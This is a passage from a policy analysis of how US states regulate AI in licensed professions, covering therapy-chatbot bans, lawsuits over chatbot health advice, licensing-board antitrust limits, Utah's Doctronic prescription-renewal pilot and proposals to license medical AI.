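States have gone further mainly in mental health. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids any individual or company to "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it (DLA Piper, 2025). Professionals may still use AI for administrative work. Nevada passed a ban the same year, with fines of up to $15,000 per violation. Utah instead allowed mental health chatbots that disclose that they are software and protect what users tell them (Quartz, 2026).

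*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of 10 November 2026. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* included any enacted law on therapy chatbots, not only bans, and counted five states in April 2026, including Idaho and Utah. Ruder's list mixes two approaches. Tennessee's law is mainly about presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, which makes it closer to AB 489 than to the Illinois ban. Maine makes it an unfair trade practice to offer AI therapy without a licensed professional, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, so the state treats it as a consumer protection matter as well as a licensing one.

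Many of these bans do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which companies do not market as therapy, according to The Star's *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025). Some specialised apps have blocked users in states with bans, and those users may take the same problems to a general chatbot, which might be less suitable. A Virginia legislator who proposed a ban modelled on Illinois's cited the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, according to an article on the Ohio House of Representatives website. But those chatbots were not therapy products, so a ban on therapy products might not have stopped the teenagers from using them.

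The bans also apply regardless of how well a product works. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a therapy chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had improved more among its users than among people on a waiting list. That is a low bar, since the trial did not compare Therabot with a human therapist and researchers monitored the conversations. Even much stronger results, however, would not let a company offer Therabot on its own in Illinois.

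Liability for advice depends on whether it injured someone, not on who did the work. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive and was effectively practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor has also sued, claiming that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). No court has yet decided whether the allegations in either case are true.

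A licence would not settle either case. A licensed doctor who ordered a dangerous schedule could still be liable for falling below the standard of care. Courts will have to choose what to compare a chatbot with, such as a competent doctor, a careful software company or the website the patient would otherwise have read. Comparing it with a doctor would protect patients most, but might also lead companies to refuse medical questions that their systems answer well. Liability leaves useful products on the market, but it works only after someone has suffered harm and can prove the cause.

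### Antitrust limits on licensing boards

Boards run by practitioners must be careful how they enforce these rules. The leading case, *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC*, involved a board on which six of the eight members were practising dentists. When beauty salons and shopping-centre kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them and their suppliers to stop. Many of the businesses closed, although the board had not asked a court whether whitening was dentistry.

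The Federal Trade Commission accused the board of suppressing competition. State governments are generally immune from federal antitrust law, and the board argued that it was part of the state government. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. The Court held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is immune only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to overrule them, and not work in the same market.

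LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online, soon tested the ruling. In June 2015 it sued the North Carolina State Bar for $10.5 million, arguing that the bar had illegally excluded it from the market. In a settlement that October, LegalZoom agreed to have local lawyers review its templates and could keep selling its documents.

The ruling limits only some actions against chatbots. If a board of doctors wrote to Character.AI and ordered it to close, the board would risk antitrust liability, as the dentists did. Pennsylvania's board instead went to court, where a judge will decide whether the company broke the law. Boards in California can do the same under AB 489. The therapy bans came from legislatures, which antitrust law treats as the state itself. A profession can also persuade legislators to ban its competitors without violating antitrust law.

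### Free speech and advice

Chatbots give advice in words, so a ban on that advice may restrict speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct even when this incidentally affects speech. Therapy and legal advice are harder to classify as conduct than surgery is, because they often consist entirely of talk.

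The Supreme Court returned to this problem in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who works with clients only by talking to them, challenged a state law that forbids therapists to try to change a child's sexual orientation or gender identity. Colorado argued that it was regulating a treatment delivered through speech. In March 2026 the court ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one. It held that the law, as applied to her conversations, discriminated between viewpoints because it let counsellors support a young person's identity but not help to change it. The court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a much stricter test. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, warning that the decision threatened states' ability to regulate medical care.

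The decision does not automatically defeat the AI therapy bans. Illinois forbids chatbots to provide therapy whatever opinions they express, so the state is not favouring one viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately that a law restricting therapists' speech without taking sides would raise a harder question. Lawyers had one encouraging result in September 2025, when a federal appeals court applied a more lenient test to New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice. That case, *Upsolve v. James*, involved volunteers who wanted to help people sued over debts. But the court decided it before *Chiles*, and other judges may now be less willing to follow it.

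A company also has to establish that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument from Character Technologies at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The company can still argue that users have a right to receive information, which does not require the chatbot to have rights.

A free speech challenge is least likely to succeed against a ban on false claims to hold a licence, since states have long been able to punish misleading statements about a commercial service. A general ban on chatbots giving legal advice would be much more vulnerable to such a challenge, especially if it stopped people from getting an accurate answer to a simple question.

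### Whom the rules protect

Professions have long said that these rules protect the public. The Illinois Supreme Court gave the same reason in 1841, when it rejected a legal document signed by an unlicensed agent. It said the state's licensing law protected people from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". Many other states were less strict. Kalish notes that Indiana's 1851 constitution allowed any voter to practise law. Illinois added its ban on corporations practising law in 1917, after companies had begun competing with lawyers for work outside the courts, which suggests that ignorance was no longer the only concern.

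Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, doubts that boards mainly protect the public. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), she found that the law required about 85% of American licensing boards to have a majority of members from the profession they regulated. For her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she spent several years attending board meetings, mostly in Tennessee. She describes boards that pursued unlicensed workers energetically but gave repeated chances to licensed doctors who had seriously harmed patients. Allensworth would keep licensing in medicine and law but take control of it away from practitioners, and she would stop licensing many less dangerous occupations.

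Her criticism fits some of the actions against chatbots better than others. Pennsylvania's action is a poor example of protectionism, because doctors lose little business to a role-playing character and a false licence number can mislead anyone. The Illinois therapy ban is a better example, because the state's chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported it and it reserves paid work for the association's members regardless of whether a particular product is safe. Her criticism does not apply to Nippon Life's lawsuit, because the insurer sued to recover its own costs.

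The boards can reasonably reply that a person who is depressed or has epilepsy is badly placed to test a chatbot's advice, and that waiting for injuries before acting would mean accepting some deaths. A board's leniency towards bad doctors is a reason to reform the board, but it does not make an untested chatbot safer. A legislature could also ban AI therapy for now and specify what evidence would lead it to lift the ban, which would be easier to defend than a ban with no such test.

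Boards could also make their motives easier to judge by publishing who complained about each chatbot and what harm they reported. In the North Carolina dental case, most complaints came from dentists whose main concern was the low prices, and few complaints warned of harm to customers.

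## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the medical board

While Illinois and several other states have banned some uses of AI in healthcare, Utah invited companies to apply for exemptions from its licensing rules. In January 2026 it announced that an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic would renew prescriptions, work that the law reserves for licensed practitioners. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first of its kind. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only once the system was running.

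### Utah's regulatory sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which the state waives specific rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under monitoring. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016 for new financial products. Utah's AI sandbox dates from 2024, when the legislature passed Senate Bill 149 and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the AI office) in the state's Department of Commerce.

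A company tells the AI office which rule hinders its product and how it will keep users safe. The office can then relax that rule for that product for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that normally enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. Each agreement must limit what the product may do and specify what the company will report, and the office must audit the company while the agreement lasts.

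Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that slow-moving regulators were in "real danger" of getting stuck. A sandbox lets a state collect evidence before it changes a rule for everyone. But the office's stated aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and it both chooses and judges the pilots.

The first agreements were modest. In December 2024 the office gave ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers, 30 days to correct any conversation that strayed into therapy requiring a licence (Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*). Another company, Dentacor, received an exemption for software that helps diagnose dental conditions (JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). Doctronic, by contrast, wanted its AI eventually to do reserved work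 without a practitioner approving each case.

Utah's Division of Professional Licensing licenses the state's doctors, and the medical board advises it. The statute directs the AI office to consult the relevant agencies. The state treated the Division as the relevant agency, so on its reading the office did not have to consult the board.

### The agreement with Doctronic

The AI office, the Division and Doctronic signed the contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, although its heading still includes the word "Draft" (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, 2026). The state announced it more than ten weeks later, on 6 January 2026, and officials could have told the board in that time.

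In the contract, the Division promised not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against the AI's renewals. It also relaxed parts of the rules on remote healthcare, including a duty to keep medical records that patients can see. Finally, it promised not to pursue the practitioner named on the prescription for unprofessional conduct over the renewal, as long as that person only serves as the named prescriber and never deals with the patient.

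This is nearly the opposite of the English arrangement, which holds named solicitors accountable for whatever their firm's software produces. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the professionals' licensing standards as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the third promise. A doctor who actually reviews a renewal does more than lend a name, so the waiver probably doesn't cover the reviewers. Patients kept their right to sue.

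A patient renewing a blood-pressure prescription creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The system looks up their prescription history on Surescripts, a network that records which medicines pharmacies have dispensed. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system sends the pharmacy a renewal marked as AI-generated. Doctronic charged $4 for each renewal at launch, according to Medical Economics (2026).

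The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs on an agreed list, which originally had 192 entries, from vitamin E to blood thinners. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass a case to a doctor if the information conflicts, the case falls outside the guidelines, or the patient or pharmacist asks. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

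The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

The contract listed what Doctronic had to measure, such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but it did not set a pass mark. The sample was also small. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no serious mistakes, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate of such mistakes was below about one in 80. Most of those renewals might be for low-risk drugs, in which case doctors would learn little about how safely the AI renewed blood thinners. The state later improved this rule and now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines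 before that group can leave phase one.

Doctronic's application relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The AI's first-choice diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2%. Treatment plans can agree much more often than diagnoses because different illnesses often need the same treatment. A cold and mild flu, for example, are both usually treated with rest and fluids. Neither figure measures how well the AI renews prescriptions, which depends more on noticing changes in an existing illness than on diagnosing a new one.

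### The board's letter and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eight physicians and three physician assistants signed, while one physician and both public members did not. The table compares the letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026) with the state's reply the next day, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026).

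| Issue | The board, 20 April | The state, 21 April |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The board heard about the pilot only after the system was live | Several medical professionals reviewed it before launch, and Boyd explained it to the board in March |
| Clinical risk | Every renewal requires reassessment, or patients may stay on unsuitable drugs for months or years | The AI checks what a doctor would check and passes on difficult cases |
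| Money | Financial motives had overridden patient safety | The state has no interest in any company's finances |
| Suspension | Suspend the pilot pending further discussion | No, because a doctor still approves every renewal |
| The board's role | People with medical backgrounds must review every proposal first | The board is advisory, and can help to review data and future proposals |

The state had the better argument about immediate suspension. In phase one a doctor could stop any bad renewal, so suspending the pilot would have prevented little harm. The board also gave no evidence for its accusation about money. The board's argument about consultation was stronger. Boyd's explanation in March came more than two months after the announcement, and the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 March list only six members as present.

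The state also criticised the board's procedure, because members had written the letter outside a public meeting. The board corrected this on 21 May by voting unanimously to ratify the letter and enter it into the record, according to the minutes. It also voted to hold another meeting with the AI office about how to regulate the pilots safely. Alan Smith, the board's chair, warned that an AI's advice is only as good as its information, and that patients may leave out part of their medical history.

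Later in the same meeting, the board found that a physician had not complied with the terms of probation and voted to support suspending the physician's licence. That vote was also formally advice to the Division, but supporting a suspension is a routine part of the board's work, and the board had no similar procedure for a software company.

### What doctors found when they checked the AI

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the office by about three months into the pilot. In its analyses of cases where doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards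 made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

In May, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor. For every 100 requests, the reviewing doctor approved about 66 of the 72 recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as recent blood tests, about the other six or so. Doctors thought that about nine of the 28 requests passed to them did not need their attention.

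A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors accepted the AI's recommendation in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the system's favor, because reviewing only the cases that the first doctor had questioned could raise the approval rate but never lower it. A fairer test would also have a second doctor recheck a sample of the approved renewals without knowing what the first had decided.

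The review was also weak because Doctronic's own physicians conducted it, using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a failing kidney, the AI and the doctor could both approve the renewal and count as agreeing. The results therefore do not resolve Smith's objection. The AI office has started an independent evaluation, which could address the objection if the evaluators compare the AI's decisions with patients' full medical records.

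The system that produced these results may also soon change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. The AI office said it was in no hurry for that. A less cautious version would need new checks, because the earlier reviews would not show how often it wrongly approves a renewal.

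Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch. Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as checking 10% of cases, a much weaker test than the contract's review of every renewal. The pilot's first term ran until October 2026, and the AI office's published answers treat any continuation as a separate decision. In October, Utah expanded the programme by approving three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

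Some of the newer terms are stricter. Nolla Health's AI may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, which goes further than renewing a doctor's prescription. At first, two independent Utah physicians must approve each prescription. Reviews can take place after the prescription is issued only once the AI and the physicians have agreed at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed none of the warning signs that should stop it. Doctronic's original contract had neither threshold.

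### Missing medical records

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written about two weeks after the board's letter, has the most useful discussion of clinical risk. It considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that another clinic has prescribed an anti-inflammatory painkiller, but not that the patient's last kidney test was worrying. The office accepted that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

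The office argued that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without studying each patient's recent tests. Utah pharmacists may also give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission, for up to 30 days or the amount last dispensed. This is a fair reply to the board, which compared the AI with a careful reassessment that patients don't always get. But the office conceded that its comparison was incomplete. A local pharmacist may know the patient, and emergency refills are not meant to be the usual way to get a drug for years.

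The office proposed a compromise in which Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but patients could refuse both. The office considered this safe enough because the drug list already left out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That reasoning is weak because the list included metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for thyroid disease, and the same memorandum lists kidney and thyroid tests among the useful information that Surescripts lacks. The office also proposed requiring laboratory results on file for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug.

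Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly objected to some of the riskier drugs on the list. In response, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and asking patients about bleeding before renewing blood thinners. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines. The memorandum also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service that said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The AI office now says that companies in the sandbox may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either self-insure or buy insurance against it.

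### Between state licensing and the FDA

States decide who may practise medicine, while the FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, including some software. An AI that renews prescriptions could fall under both systems, because it can be seen either as practising medicine or as a medical device that a company supplies to many patients.

Utah can waive only its own rules, and the contract left federal law in force. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Not intervening is easier to defend in phase one, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from device regulation if it advises a health professional who can independently check the reasons for its recommendation. The exemption would be harder to claim in the later phases, when no professional checks the renewal before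 the patient receives the drug.

Federal law also helps explain why each prescription still carries a doctor's name. Under the Durham-Humphrey Amendment, a refill needs the permission of the prescriber, who must be a practitioner licensed by law. The AI office says that a doctor authorises every renewal, "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set" for the AI. It is uncertain whether a court would agree if the doctor never saw the renewal.

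Utah's medical board has lost influence, as *Professional Self-Regulation in Medicine* predicted, but the job of approving medical AI went to an office in the state's commerce department, not to the FDA. Doctronic could therefore launch its system without first proving its safety to the FDA, as a drug company must, and without the AI passing the tests that Utah sets for new doctors. The AI office has suggested to the board that the two approaches might eventually be combined, with the FDA evaluating an AI's training and the state supervising a "digital residency" (State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*).

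Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, expects similar disputes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, which also have regulatory sandboxes.

### The board's remaining influence

The pilot ended the informal expectation that the state would ask the board before changing who may do medical work. The board still advises on doctors' licences and discipline, but it never had the final decision on either, so it had no formal veto to lose.

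The board's influence over standards has partly recovered since the letter. It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals. About 40 proposals were waiting when the office asked for the board's help. The state also had other doctors to ask. Its Clinical AI Advisory Network includes physicians and pharmacists from Utah's main hospital systems, and the office's slides list Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar who has criticised the contract. The state needs doctors' knowledge but can choose which doctors to consult, so Freidson's claim that outsiders cannot evaluate professional work gives the board less power than it might seem to.

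Doctors the state selects could know more about AI than the board does, but they are also easier to replace if they object. The board has a public role and open meetings, and it could put its opposition on record even after officials had declined its request. Its refusal to endorse the pilot probably made the later safeguards more likely, although the office was also hearing from other critics. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewal is a clinical judgement, not an administrative task. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to push for strong safeguards.

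Pharmacists have kept a more direct check, because they can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong. Pharmacists lost discretion over refills in the 1951 settlement, and Utah now relies on them to catch an AI's mistakes in that work. But a pharmacist usually has no more access to the patient's laboratory results than the AI does.

### Whether better access answers the objections

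The state has serious reasons to want easier access to renewals. According to Doctronic's application, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The AI office cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A patient who is about to run out of tablets may be much safer with a renewal within minutes than with an appointment in six weeks.

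However, the AI could most easily fail the patients who would gain most from it, those with no regular doctor. They have nobody else to order a kidney test or notice that a drug has stopped working. If renewals become easy enough, some patients may put off finding a doctor. The rule requiring a visit after a limited number of renewals helps if the patient can get an appointment.

The state also cites an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent far fewer deaths than that. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and that share includes patients who cannot afford the drug. The AI cannot help someone who has the tablets but stops taking them because of side effects, unless that person comes back and says so.

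The best reason to run a pilot is to gather evidence, but phase one provides little evidence about access because a doctor must still approve each renewal. The AI office also admits that people who choose to use the system may differ from other patients. It could address both problems by randomly assigning willing patients to either an AI renewal or a prompt video appointment with a doctor, then comparing missed doses, hospital visits and overdue blood tests. This would be feasible because Doctronic already employs doctors who offer video appointments. To protect patients during the trial, a doctor outside the company could review each AI renewal within a day, using the patient's full record where one exists.

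Mello says most of the drugs on the list are low risk, which makes them a sensible place to start. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she is more worried that approving one use of AI quickly leads to many more. Utah approved new pilots before it had published strong evidence of benefit from the first. The state could limit this by requiring the medical board to vote publicly before any pilot leaves phase one, and requiring officials to explain in writing whenever they overrule it. The board would remain advisory, but the public would know of its objections before doctors stopped approving each prescription.

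## Proposals to license medical AI

Utah suspended some of its rules for one company so that an AI system could renew prescriptions. Other proposals would make such permission permanent, but they differ on whether to grant it to a company, to an AI system or for a single clinical task. They all require a way to tell whether an AI system is good enough to treat patients, and the exams doctors take are a poor guide to that.

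### The Cicero Institute's bill

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for any state legislature to introduce, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). Version 2.0 came out in August and version 2.1 on 25 September. The clauses below are from the August version. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an article by the physician Azra Bihorac, describes the same main provisions in the September version.

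The licence would go to the company that runs a clinical AI service, not to the software or to a doctor, so this is entity regulation. A company would need one if its AI acts on patients' cases, for example by diagnosing a condition or prescribing drugs other than controlled substances. AI that only advises would mostly be exempt unless the condition is critical or urgent. An unlicensed company's chatbot could tell a patient that her blood-pressure tablet still looks suitable, but the company would need a licence before its system sent the renewal to a pharmacy.

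New companies would start in a regulatory sandbox with a provisional licence, normally for at least two years. To get a full licence, a company would have to show that its AI performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human in the same or a similar specialty. The director of the state's licensing division could shorten the two years for a company that had already shown this. A company with a full licence from another state could usually skip the provisional stage, unless that state's rules protected patients materially less. This would give companies an incentive to apply first in the state with the quickest regulator.

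During the provisional period, the director could limit the number of patients, the area served and the conditions treated, or require doctors to check the AI's decisions. But the limits on numbers and area would not apply to consenting patients if a doctor attested that they had a severe illness, lived in an area short of health workers or could not get an appointment in time. As in Utah, these patients have the most to gain but could also be hurt most by a mistake, so those two limits would do little to reduce the harm from an unproven system.

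The bill's best-known clause grants a licence automatically if the state does not decide in time. The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full ethics review. If the director misses the deadline, the company gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days once it swears that it meets the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. If a company applied on 1 January and the state never replied, the company could treat patients from about 1 May to 30 July although no official had found its system safe. A deadline is reasonable, since a regulator could otherwise block a company by doing nothing, but instead of granting a licence when the deadline passes, the state could refund the fee or let the company ask a court to order a decision.

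An advisory board would have to approve some general rules. The governor would appoint its nine members and could remove them at any time. Four would be licensed health workers (not necessarily doctors), four would be experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration, and one would represent the public. The director would need six votes and substantial evidence of a risk to patients to adopt a rule that materially restricted licensed companies or made it harder for new ones to enter the market. Any four members could therefore block such a rule even if the other five supported it. The clause also covers benchmarks, so raising the pass mark for every company might need six votes. The director could still refuse or restrict a single company's licence without a board vote.

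The institute defends the two-thirds rule as protection against professions that want to keep out competitors. North Carolina's dentists showed that this danger is real. But the four health workers could not pass a restriction by themselves even if only five votes were required, so requiring a sixth mainly protects companies from restrictions that at least one other member also supports.

Finally, the bill would bar every other licensing board from restricting the use of a licensed AI service or professionals' reliance on it, though boards could still regulate doctors' independent conduct. A medical board with good evidence that doctors were trusting a licensed system too readily might be unable to discipline them for it.

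Some clauses are stricter than the rules for human doctors. Companies could not show advertisements during a consultation and would have to disclose any financial tie to a pharmacy or specialist the AI recommended. They would also need a plan for transferring patients' records within 72 hours if they went out of business. These are sensible protections against how a software company might try to make money from patients.

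### What happened in Idaho and Iowa

Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced versions of the bill in March 2026, but neither passed. Idaho's version reached the House on 25 March and went to the Business Committee the same day, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026). Iowa's version got slightly further, as House lawmakers advanced it. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for a group of independent doctors, told Iowa Public Radio (2026) that somebody with healthcare training should act as a safety check while the models were so new.

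Opposition came from advocates of small government as well as from doctors. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, gave the Idaho bill a score of minus six for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which marks bills down for enlarging government. The bill would have created a new 11-member board. In the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act*, the January version of the model bill, the board was an independent regulator. By August the institute had reduced it to nine advisers and given most of its powers to the director. The change may appeal to legislators who dislike new agencies, but it leaves more decisions to one official.

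Legislators in other states may introduce the bill in 2027. In June it was among the draft policies on the website of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network through which state legislators share model bills (ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*).

### Licensing a system or a task

The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 is a narrower proposal that would settle whether an AI system can legally prescribe drugs. Under the Durham-Humphrey Amendment, only a practitioner "licensed by law" can prescribe. The bill would let an AI system count as such a practitioner if the state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Congress has not passed the bill. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Congress had enacted no significant law on AI in healthcare by May 2026.

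The two bills conflict. One type of Cicero licence is for services that do not rely on FDA clearance, and companies with only that licence would not qualify under the federal bill. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* presents licensing without clearance as a benefit, because companies would not have to wait years. The institute wants states to license AI as a "clinical practice" instead of regulating it as a product. But a state cannot exempt software from federal law by renaming it, and the model bill does not authorise anything that federal law expressly prohibits. A company could get a state licence quickly and then find that its system was an illegal medical device.

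Licensing AI also has academic support. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, by Eric Bressman and colleagues, suggests that licensing AI as clinicians are licensed might work better than regulating it as a device, and JAMA published a licensing framework for autonomous clinical AI in 2026. Licensing is attractive because device approval works best for a product with one fixed purpose, whereas a general medical AI may handle a rash, a cough and a repeat prescription within an hour, as a family doctor does.

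The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, proposes that AI systems be authorised for specific tasks. Its October 2026 framework said that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it by continuing to perform well. As Nonalgorithmic notes, the AMA defined licensure in a footnote as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity", not as a licence to practise medicine. A state might authorise a system to renew prescriptions for certain blood-pressure drugs for adults who have had a kidney test in the past year. In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

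| Proposal | What it would authorise | Evidence or approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero Institute's bill | A company, within limits on what its AI does | Performance at least equal to a prudent human's, usually after a provisional licence |
| Healthy Technology Act | An AI system, to prescribe drugs | FDA approval, clearance or authorisation, and permission from the state |
| AMA's October framework | A defined clinical function | Evidence at the start and continued good performance |
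| Delaware's HB 191 | No AI system as a doctor, nurse or physician assistant | None would be enough |

The last of these had passed Delaware's House by January 2026 (American College of Surgeons, 2026). It would stop an AI system from holding a human professional's licence or using the title. It might not stop a state from adopting the Cicero bill, because that bill creates a separate kind of provider. The AMA's November policy has the same weakness if it only rules out licensing AI as a physician.

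Bihorac argues that the AMA and the Cicero Institute disagree about what a state should license. This difference is smaller in practice, because a Cicero licence would also limit a company to tasks for which it had validated its AI. They disagree more about the role of doctors. Under an existing AMA policy, reproduced in the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a doctor who could do the same work without AI should, with few exceptions, be able to override the AI's medical decisions. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reported that the AMA repeated in August that doctors must remain central to care. If AI can earn authority through evidence, the AMA ought to state what evidence would let a system work without a doctor who can override it. Otherwise its framework could become another way to protect its members' jobs.

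The AMA also wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for their failures and carry suitable insurance. This suits its members, but it is also fair, since doctors usually cannot inspect or change the model. The Cicero bill would require insurance too, giving the example of $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. A single software fault could exhaust that coverage, as it could Garfield's. The bill also caps compensation for pain and suffering during the provisional period, when the system is least proven, except in cases of gross negligence or worse.

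### Why passing an exam is not enough

In 2023 Tiffany Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had scored at or near the pass mark on sample questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination without special training. Later models have scored over 90% on similar questions. If a medical licence certified only what the exam tests, these results would amount to absorption of expertise, and the state would have little reason to refuse AI a licence.

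An exam uses only a sample of the questions that could be asked. A candidate who answers 85% of 300 questions correctly would probably score between 81% and 89% on a much larger set of similar questions, whether the candidate is a person or a machine. But the state wants to know how the candidate will treat patients, which is a different task from answering written questions with five possible answers.

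There is some evidence that human doctors with higher exam scores have better patient outcomes. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied about 61,000 hospital admissions in Pennsylvania of patients treated by doctors who had trained abroad. A score 20 points higher on the exam's clinical knowledge test was associated with about a 4% lower relative risk of death among a doctor's patients. The effect is modest, and it probably comes partly from the supervised training that helped doctors earn those scores. For example, a student who knows that anti-inflammatory painkillers can harm the kidneys has usually also watched a doctor ask what a patient buys without a prescription.

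A language model learns mostly from text, so it may have learned the fact about painkillers without reliably asking the question. Its training data may also have included the exam questions or close copies. Examiners can address this by writing new questions, but these still supply the relevant facts about the patient, which a doctor would have to discover.

Suhana Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested how much models depended on the familiar form of exam questions by replacing the correct answer in 68 questions with "none of the other answers", so that a model had to reject every other option. Accuracy fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points across six models. People also find such questions harder, so part of the fall may not be specific to AI, and the newest models may do better. But the range suggests that models with similar exam scores can differ a great deal in how well they handle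 a small change.

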